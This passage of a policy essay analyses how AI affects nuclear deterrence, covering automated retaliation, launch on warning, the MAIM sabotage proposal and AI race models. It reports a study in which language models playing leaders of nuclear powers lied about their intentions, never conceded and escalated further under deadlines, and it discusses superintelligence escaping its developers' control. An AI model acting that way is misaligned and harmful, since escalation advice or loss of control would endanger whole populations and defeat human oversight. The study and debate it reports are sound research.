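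In this account, a person still made the final decision. Most accounts also describe Perimeter firing rockets to transmit the launch order to missile commanders. But the public evidence is thin, and some of it comes from interviews with former Soviet insiders. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sources disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

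A system like Perimeter can make a crisis safer. Leaders who trust it can wait out an ambiguous alarm because they know that, if the alarm is real, retaliation will follow even if they die. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could make the sensors and the communications check fail together, by triggering the sensors and cutting the link to the leadership. The officer in the bunker would then have to decide with very little information.

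Britain prepares for the same situation with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes one to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, who keeps it locked in a safe. A commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government opens the letter and follows it. The prime minister can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander or place the submarine under an ally's command.

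The British method is slower, but Britain can accept the delay because its weapons are at sea. A submarine commander can spend days checking whether the government still exists. Many Soviet missiles were in silos, which an attacker could have destroyed within minutes of the first explosion. If AI made submarines easy to find, British commanders would have much less time to check.

### More warheads, dispersal and delegated authority

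The simplest response to a better first strike is to build more weapons. Public estimates from early 2025 put military stockpiles at about 4,300 warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

No treaty has limited American or Russian deployed strategic warheads since New START expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China all want to deploy more strategic weapons, as well as tactical weapons that would be "more usable" in a regional war.

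A larger arsenal helps less against a more effective attack. If an attacker can destroy 90 percent of China's warheads, expanding the arsenal from 600 to 1,000 raises the number that survive from 60 to 100. If the attacker can destroy 99 percent, the number rises only from 6 to 10. But building more warheads doesn't force anyone to decide faster, so it adds less to the risk of accidental war than most of the alternatives.

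Dispersing mobile launchers works faster, but the rival may not be able to tell a precaution from preparations for an attack.

A government can also delegate the authority to launch, so that killing its leaders no longer prevents retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. But delegation also lets more people start a nuclear war. If 20 commanders have the authority, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it during a crisis, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.999²⁰). The danger would be greater if a false report reached all 20 at once.

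### Launch on warning

A state can also save its silo-based missiles by launching them before the attacker's warheads land, which is called launch on warning. The United States and Russia already have this option, and the Pentagon believes that China is developing it. A state with working satellites and radars mostly needs orders and training to adopt it, so it can be the quickest counter to a new weapon.

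Suppose the leader in AI needs 36 months to build a system for destroying its rival's land-based missiles. The rival is 12 months behind in AI and can switch to launch on warning in 1 month. If it notices the system only when it enters service, the window test gives min(12 + 36, 36 + 1) − 36 = 1 month. If it notices 12 months after work begins, the test gives min(12 + 36, 12 + 1) − 36 = −23 months, meaning that the rival is ready 23 months before the system enters service. A change of orders can therefore close the window in time when decoys or new submarines would arrive too late, provided that the rival's sensors and communications still work.

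The drawback is that leaders have very little time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 8 minutes to confirm the attack and brief the president, and crews need 7 minutes to receive and carry out an order. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If a submarine near the coast fires a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the president has no time to decide unless the state shortens one of the other steps.

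AI could shorten the analysis. If software cut it from 8 minutes to 2, the president would have 21 minutes in the first case and 3 in the second. But AI could also speed up conventional fighting. Horowitz warns that a state afraid of losing a war before it can think about nuclear weapons might adopt launch on warning or delegate authority in advance.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. If he had trusted the system, the Soviet leadership might have ordered retaliation.

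Better software could make such errors rarer, but the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real at that rate, and how likely it would be if AI reduced false alarms to one day in 10,000.

| Chance of an attack that day | False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 day in 10,000 |
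|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (a severe crisis) | 50% real | 91% real |
| 1 in 1 million (an ordinary day) | 0.1% real | 1% real |

Even with the improved system, 99 percent of the alarms on ordinary days would be false. Officers who know how rarely the system makes mistakes may trust its alarms even on those days. Psychologists call this automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

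There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks between great powers, so engineers have to train nuclear warning software on simulated ones. They can't be sure that a real attack, or the next strange reflection of sunlight, would resemble the simulations.

### Which states would take risks with AI

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more willing it is to take risks with nuclear AI. A state that fears a disarming strike may accept unreliable software to gain speed, but a state that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from such software.

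In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But Russia has worked on the uncrewed Poseidon nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear-armed bombers without pilots. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation because they are more vulnerable. Dictators have another motive to automate, since software can't refuse an order or join a coup.

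Horowitz expects armed forces to trust a new AI system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads them to deploy a system before it is reliable. Too little trust is also risky, because officers might ignore good software that could have identified a false alarm.

This theory is plausible but has little evidence so far, as Horowitz acknowledges. His examples have other explanations. Russia has reason to want Poseidon even if it trusts its missiles, because a torpedo can go around a missile shield. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it developed Perimeter, but it doubted that anyone would be alive to order their use. A state therefore needs confidence in its command system as well as its weapons, and AI-driven cyberattacks could undermine confidence in the command system before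 confidence in the weapons.

If Horowitz is right, a growing lead in AI could make the leading country less safe. Every improvement in its ability to find missiles would give its rival another reason to automate retaliation, and the rival would probably do so with worse AI.

There is little public information on how far armed forces have brought AI into nuclear operations. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) say that these operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it has made some progress in using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association is more alarmed, and describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control.

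### Automated threats as a bargaining tool

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to win a confrontation. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system could work the same way, because it would carry out the threat even though doing so would be suicidal.

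Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles against his forces. This version of the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should ignore it.

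They then read a version in which Putin openly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. Some participants read that Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

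In the first sample, 800 members of the public, an open nuclear threat raised the share who thought a nuclear attack more likely than not from 35 to 56 percent and lowered support for crossing Putin's line from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows the effect of adding automation to an open threat, for this sample and for 117 members of Parliament.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament |
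|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Strong opposition at 20% instead of 11% | Support down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not statistically significant |

The first version of the automated threat included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for a second sample of about 1,060 members of the public, because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to cross the line.

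The results for members of Parliament are the most relevant because these respondents are closest to real decisions. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer was in control, yet fewer would defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a machine. Others may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

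The experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of automation. Participants knew for certain that Russia had switched its system on, whereas a real government would struggle to verify what another state's software would do. Horowitz himself points out elsewhere that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. A leader would automate retaliation only if they valued the extra leverage more than the ability to change course.

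The scenario is also very different from Perimeter because Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to keep territory he has seized, and people have good reason to doubt such a threat. Perimeter's threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, so automating it adds less credibility. The main benefit of automating it is that retaliation no longer depends on a few leaders surviving.

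In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave the United States so little time to respond that it may need an automated system of its own. AI might also make early warning more accurate, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and the case against it is stronger than the case for it. Automated systems have failed in other fields even after extensive testing. Faulty flight-control software caused two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In 2010, automated trading cut the value of the American stock market by about a trillion dollars within minutes. The market recovered, but a mistaken nuclear strike could not be undone. Software can also reflect its owners' fears. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union fed selective data into VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American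 first strike. Its biased results contributed to a Soviet nuclear alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

The risk of a mistaken launch also builds up over time. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each year has about a 3 percent chance of doing so over 30 years (1 − 0.999³⁰). The system helps only if a rival seriously considers an attack during that time. Soviet leaders could limit the risk by leaving Perimeter switched off until a crisis, but false alarms are most dangerous during a crisis.

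### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Even if people control every launch, AI could influence their decisions if they ask a model what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved when playing the leaders rather than advising them. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

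The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then secretly chose one of 30 moves. The moves ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities, with sanctions and conventional war in between. A nuclear move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move would know it was an accident.

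Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and that 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The 95 percent may be too high because it includes every move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those moves are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a less extreme move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

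Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest move the models made was to return their forces to where they had started, which made up about 7 percent of all moves played. Nuclear threats also worked badly, as the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear move.

The effect of deadlines may matter most for AI advice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models. It typically escalated no further than sending tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six out of eight and typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. A government that tested this model only in exercises without deadlines would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate under one.

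Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that has helped restrain human leaders, or that the human taboo on nuclear use is weaker than it looks because no crisis has tested it hard enough. But the design of the game may explain much of the escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme move gained territory, so a side that made a concession normally lost territory. Threats against cities did not count in full until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models couldn't see the scores assigned to moves, but they could see the territory change after each turn.

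Most importantly for deterrence, the game had no assured retaliation. It ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that struck alone could gain enough territory to win before its opponent responded. A nuclear first strike could therefore succeed in the game, which is what second-strike forces exist to prevent.

The instructions also pushed the models towards war. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, they were told that all options "must be considered" because defeat would end the nation's independence. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario's story. The study covered only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results can't establish how often an AI system would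 recommend a nuclear strike.

Payne's games also left out the human leader. A model that plays a ruthless premier may give different advice when a president asks for a range of options, and the president may ignore that advice. But there is a real risk that the model's list will omit the option that could end the crisis. John F. Kennedy helped to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. No model in Payne's games made that kind of concession. Kimball of the Arms Control Association fears that commanders under pressure will get computer-generated lists of options that leave out creative solutions.

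AI advice is likely to be most tempting, and least safe, under launch on warning. A president with only a few minutes would have little time to question an AI model's reasoning, and GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a short deadline can change that reasoning. Before relying on such a model, a government would need to test it with false alarms, short deadlines and opponents willing to compromise.

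### What the 2024 agreement leaves open

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have done so.

The agreement rules out letting a computer launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it doesn't stop AI from analysing warning data, estimating the enemy's intentions and ranking the president's options. Perimeter would arguably comply, because in most accounts an officer in a bunker made the final decision. So would a launch-on-warning system that gave a president three minutes to approve the software's recommendation.

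Governments have not agreed on what human control means in practice or how to enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to keep effective human control. He also proposes technical talks on automatic barriers that would stop AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Moving away from plans for prompt retaliation would help more, because it would give leaders time to exercise the control they have promised to keep.

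Verification would be difficult because satellite images show how many silos a state has, but not whether a person or a program decides inside a command post. Horowitz adds that the states least sure of their second-strike capability may be the least willing to sign, because they have the most to gain from automatic retaliation.

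## Sabotage as deterrence and the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that fears a disarming strike could attack the AI project that would make one possible, instead of waiting for the new weapons and then hiding its missiles from them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to threaten such attacks and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In the late 1940s, some Americans similarly argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Most of the sabotage that MAIM relies on is much milder than a preventive war, which makes the threat more believable but also makes it easier for the target to recover.

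### Why a rival would act early

The proposal starts from the risks a trailing state faces if it does nothing while its rival builds a superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to escape nuclear retaliation and dictate terms. Either outcome threatens the trailing state's survival, so it has reason to act without knowing which is more likely. It has to act before the system works, because the rival could use a working system to defend itself.

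Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps that the trailing state could take. It would begin by spying on its rival's project, and could then secretly interfere with training so that the model performs worse than its developers expect. If that failed, it could openly disrupt a data centre or its power supply with cyberattacks. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres, though the paper describes these as probably unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

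The paper claims that this threat already deters, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. A government seeking AI dominance has to assume that a rival will wreck the project before it succeeds. Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, since each side only has to recognise how vulnerable it is.

But vulnerability deters only if leaders take it into account, and the leading AI companies have kept building more powerful systems since "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared. One could fairly reply that selling a better commercial model is not a bid for dominance, but in that case nobody has yet tested the threat.

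To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and which responses would follow, and companies to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) still expect states to threaten sabotage, but say that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence. This more conditional claim is easier to defend than the claim that such a system already exists.

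### How sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation

The name MAIM invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the state threatens | The rival's cities | The rival's AI project |
| When it must carry out the threat | After the rival attacks | Before the rival's AI is ready |
| Whether it can see the forbidden act | Yes, once warheads explode | Only in part, because progress is gradual and partly secret |
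| Whether the threshold is clear | Fairly clear for an attack on the homeland | No agreed threshold exists |
| Whether the target can recover | Not for decades, if ever | Perhaps within months |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A state with secure submarines can wait until it is certain that a nuclear attack has happened before retaliating. Under MAIM, a state has to act on a forecast of what its rival's AI will soon be able to do. If it waits for proof, it may act too late, and if the forecast is wrong, it will have attacked a rival for no reason.

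The threat of sabotage is in one respect more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliation cannot bring back the cities a state has already lost, so an attacker might hope that the victim's leaders would see no point in it. Sabotage, however, removes the danger that provoked it, so a state has a selfish reason to carry out the threat even if it never promised to.

The punishment is also much smaller than in nuclear deterrence, where a government that starts a war may lose its country. A government whose AI project fails loses money and time and can try again. The last step in the proposal, threatening targets unrelated to AI, is very important because without it a state that bids for dominance risks nothing worse than failing to get it.

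### Red lines and hidden progress

AI development has no single, clear-cut event comparable to the first Soviet nuclear test. Models improve with each release, companies use their best ones internally before announcing them, and nobody can say exactly when a useful research assistant becomes a system that could overturn the military balance.

The main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that the proposal requires states to observe each other's progress reliably, which is harder than its proponents admit. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or train a new model, or whether researchers have found a method that needs far fewer chips.

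Experts disagree about how easy a dangerous project would be to recognise. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible facilities, whereas civilian and military AI are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but companies train today's most capable models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

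Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others can check. This could help with weapons already in use, but would help much less with a project whose owner wants to keep it secret.

Delays in intelligence reporting make the problem worse. Suppose a rival could go from automating AI research to having a decisive weapon in 6 months. If spies' reports are 3 months old and a government needs 2 months to decide and act, it has 1 month to spare. If automated research cuts the 6 months to 3, the sabotage comes 2 months too late. The government could set an earlier red line, such as a limit on data centre size, but then many ordinary commercial projects would cross it.

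Even a clear red line has drawbacks. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, notes that an explicit line makes a threat more credible but also shows an opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and he finds many cases in the past decade of American and Russian leaders failing to follow through on such threats. Backing down is especially easy with AI because each new model is only slightly better than the last, so no single step seems worth a confrontation.

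Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race could give states a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, also writing in the volume, considers speed itself a danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The openness Kreps wants would help MAIM, but the speed would leave rivals less time to respond.

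### How much sabotage could achieve

Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. The researchers still know how to build the model, and the developer can keep copies of its code and weights elsewhere. Suppose each successful attack delays the leader by three months. A two-year delay would then take eight successful attacks. If each had a 70 percent chance of working, the chance of all eight working would be about 6 percent (0.7⁸), and the leader would probably improve its security after the first.

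A short delay can still be valuable if the race is close. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so two or three such attacks could cancel the American lead. A rival would most fear a leader that was years ahead, and the same attacks would do little to stop it.

The leader could also hide its computing power underground or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that underground data centres would take several times as long to build, cost far more and still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. A rival could also act during construction. These are good arguments against burying one enormous data centre, but they apply less well to a project that uses many ordinary-looking sites. Coordinating a training run across distant sites is technically harder, however.

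Mueller adds that a leader has to protect laboratories, chip factories, power stations, data centres, models and people, and that an attacker can choose whichever is least protected. Security measures also slow the work. A credible threat of sabotage could therefore delay a project even without an attack, because the leader would spend time and money guarding against one.

### The 2026 strikes on data centres

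Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) did not establish whether Iran had targeted the data centres. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* later described American data centres in the Gulf as high-value targets for Iran.

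The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres caused structural damage and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), data centres are too large to hide easily, and their fences, guards and alarms are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. In September, Amazon admitted that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

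Iran's attack on cloud sites is strong evidence that relatively cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for a long time. The outage lasted nearly as long as Chinese models lag behind American ones on average. AI data centres are usually much larger than the sites Iran hit, so they should be easier targets. They are also harder to replace, because each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

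The disruption to Amazon's services is much weaker evidence that sabotage could stop an AI project. It stayed mostly within the region, and the company told customers to move their work elsewhere. A developer with spare computing power in other countries could also move its work. The Emirates are also within 200 miles of Iran, and the two sides were already at war. To attack the largest American data centres, China would have to strike the American mainland, probably in peacetime.

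Officials in the Emirates have discussed underground data centres and anti-drone defences, which would add to the industry's already high costs and so fits the argument about the cost of protection. OpenAI had not signed a lease for a planned complex in Abu Dhabi by September, and the project appeared to have stalled. The strikes may therefore have slowed AI construction in the Gulf by frightening investors as well as by destroying equipment.

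### Attribution and escalation

Sabotage deters only if the target knows that it happened or could happen, but the mildest forms work best when nobody notices them. If a training run produces a disappointing model, the developer may not know whether the cause was a rival or a mistake in its own code. A government that suspects nothing will not be deterred from trying again, while one that wrongly suspects its rival may retaliate for an attack that never took place.

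Nuclear weapons discourage large, open attacks on the AI industry of the United States or China. Mueller thinks attacks below some level of violence would not bring a nuclear response, but that neither side is likely to know exactly where that level is, so an attacker could exceed it by accident.

Responding to sabotage in kind would be a weak punishment, because a trailing state might willingly lose its own AI project in exchange for destroying a better one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something else that the attacker values, which brings the dispute closer to an ordinary war. The saboteur likewise faces pressure to escalate if its first attempts fail.

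Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer remote data centres, which makes an attack less deadly but may also make a rival more willing to carry it out. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, placing likely targets near civilians to make the threat of retaliation for an attack more believable. This might strengthen deterrence, but many more people would die if deterrence failed.

Katzke and Futerman worry that a state could convince itself that a limited strike would stay limited. They cite a war game about a race to build extremely powerful AI, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game cannot show how likely this is in reality, since players risk nothing by starting a war.

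China might also have little interest in sabotage. Mueller suggests it could let American companies take the lead, steal or copy the results, and then use them more effectively. Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American models. A state that follows this strategy would lose something by sabotaging the projects it copies from, at least until it believed the next model would be decisive.

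### Why the fear of disaster might not stop a race

A nuclear attacker has to fear retaliation. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a shared fear of disaster would not restrain two states racing to AGI in the same way. In his model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

**V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π**

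V is the value of the prize that a successful strike would win. I is what the attacker loses by mounting the strike, whether or not it works. π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is the harm from the catastrophe that follows if it does not. On average, striking yields πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting yields zero, because the state survives with what it already has. V\* is the value of V at which the two are equal, and above it striking becomes worthwhile.

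With I = 1 and D = 100, V\* is 102 at π = 0.5, so the value of the prize would have to slightly exceed the harm from the catastrophe. At π = 0.99, V\* is about 2. But an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers has only about a 5 percent chance of destroying all of them, and at π = 0.05, V\* is 1,920. The formula treats every failure as equally bad, though, so someone who sees a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty would use a lower D for a strike that left few launchers intact.

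In the AI race, π becomes the probability that the AI does what its developer intends, V the value of AGI, I the cost of the investment, and D the harm from losing control of the AI. The first state to deploy gets a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The second gets −(1 − π)D, because an uncontrolled AI would harm both states equally. The D terms are the same in both payoffs, so a state does better by going first whenever V is above I/π, which is 2I at π = 0.5.

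But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 102, as in the nuclear case. Between 2 and 102, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each state would race to deploy an AI even though it expected to lose by it. If D rises from 100 to 1,000, the region widens to between 2 and 1,002, so a worse potential disaster doesn't discourage either state.

The result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If the other does so with probability *r*, holding back yields −*r*(1 − π)D, and the value above which going first is better becomes (I + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)D)/π. The table uses the same numbers as before, with π = 0.5.

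| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Value above which going first pays |
|---|---|
| 100% (Tan's AI race) | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

MAIM can be seen as an attempt to lower this chance. If a state could reliably sabotage its rival's project, it could safely hold back its own, and the fear of losing control would again restrain it. An agreement that both sides could verify would have the same effect. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found cooperation could be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of going first. He replies that their model describes the decision before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

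The nuclear case is also less reassuring than the formula suggests, because waiting has a payoff of zero only if the rival will not strike. In a severe crisis, a leader who expects an attack no longer believes that waiting is safe, so the reason not to strike first weakens in the same way as in Tan's AI race.

### What the second state would really lose

Tan assumes that the second state gets almost none of the prize, because the first to build AGI will dominate the other in every field. If the second state instead gets a share S, the value above which going first is worthwhile becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). At π = 0.5, a quarter share raises this threshold only from 2 to 4. With D = 100, the suicide region disappears only when the second state gets about 49.5 percent of the prize.

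Those numbers count only the new wealth that the second state misses, which makes the assumption seem unimportant. Tan gives the second state a payoff of zero, the same as a state that survives a nuclear standoff, even though he expects the second state to lose its independence. If losing the race meant subjugation, the payoff should be far below zero, and the pressure to race would be even greater than he calculates. If the loser's submarines still protected it, zero would be about right. The race would then be over a valuable prize rather than survival, and a state could more easily accept coming second.

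In the model, a state's confidence in its own safety methods also makes the race worse. Suppose a state gives itself a 50 percent chance of controlling its AI and its rival only 40 percent. With D = 100, going first seems to avoid an expected loss of 10, ten times the cost of the investment. The state would then deploy even if AGI were worthless, to stop its rival from deploying a system it considers more dangerous.

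Tan proposes sharing the prize and making developers post a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed an AI without a safety certificate. The deposit might restrain a company, but nobody could force a superpower to pay it. He also warns that better monitoring, though it would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, might lead a state to rush out its own unsafe system if it saw that its rival was about to succeed. Under MAIM, that state could sabotage its rival's project instead, though it would still have to act in a hurry.

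### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this is a reason not to race. In their view, a project that could defeat every other armed force would give rivals a reason to attack it, would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and would give the few people who ran it enough power to threaten democracy at home.

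They see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that uses so many chips and so much electricity. Or China might believe that it could win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Security creates a similar dilemma, because spies would let China keep up, but keeping them out would give it more reason to attack.

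An example in their paper shows why a government might race anyway. The government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will accept the 10 percent risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

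They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the dilemma to work as they describe it, a state that races alone should get 2 and one that holds back alone should get 0. Their printed table swaps these two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice in every case. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 1 + *p*, so a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will. If holding back together were worth only 3 to each state, that threshold would rise to 50 percent.

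In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how supporters of racing see the same choice. They represent that view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, which make racing the better choice whatever the rival does. They reject this ranking themselves. They count preventive war among several separate risks of catastrophe, and consider it especially likely if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

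The disagreement is over whether winning alone would be better than not racing. A president who trusted the country's engineers and institutions could still consider winning alone the best outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* will therefore persuade mainly those who already doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence or use it responsibly.

### Fearon's objection to the whole debate

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The assumption that it would makes both racing and sabotage seem necessary. Like Winter-Levy, he thinks the outcome of a conflict between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on which side will risk more, and he compares such a conflict to an auction rather than a wrestling match. On this view, getting AGI first would not let the United States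 dictate to China on a matter China considered vital.

Fearon objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could take over every command system, brainwash generals and stop every missile, he argues, the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Racing to build it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He therefore looks for things AGI probably could not do, such as predicting an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, or reliably estimating the odds that a disarming strike would succeed, since such a strike depends on thousands of steps that nobody can test together.

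Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. He adds that if both sides had AI that could enter each other's military networks, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work, which might make both slightly less willing to start a war.

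His argument is strongest against the idea that a state could suddenly and completely escape retaliation, but it is weaker on timing. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike more effective against another state's present forces, and that the speed of that state's response would depend on its politics and organisations. He guesses that few leaders would plan a first strike in cold blood, and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

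If Fearon is right, attacking a rival's AI project would mean risking a war to prevent something that was unlikely to happen. He would rather states protect their ability to retaliate. He also wants the United States and China to work together against what he considers a greater danger, AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. But a government could be wrong about AGI and still attack. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was months away from disarming them, they might attack its data centres unless they accepted Fearon's reasoning or had prepared their country to outlast an American lead.

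## RAND's crisis exercises and its strategy for outlasting a rival's lead

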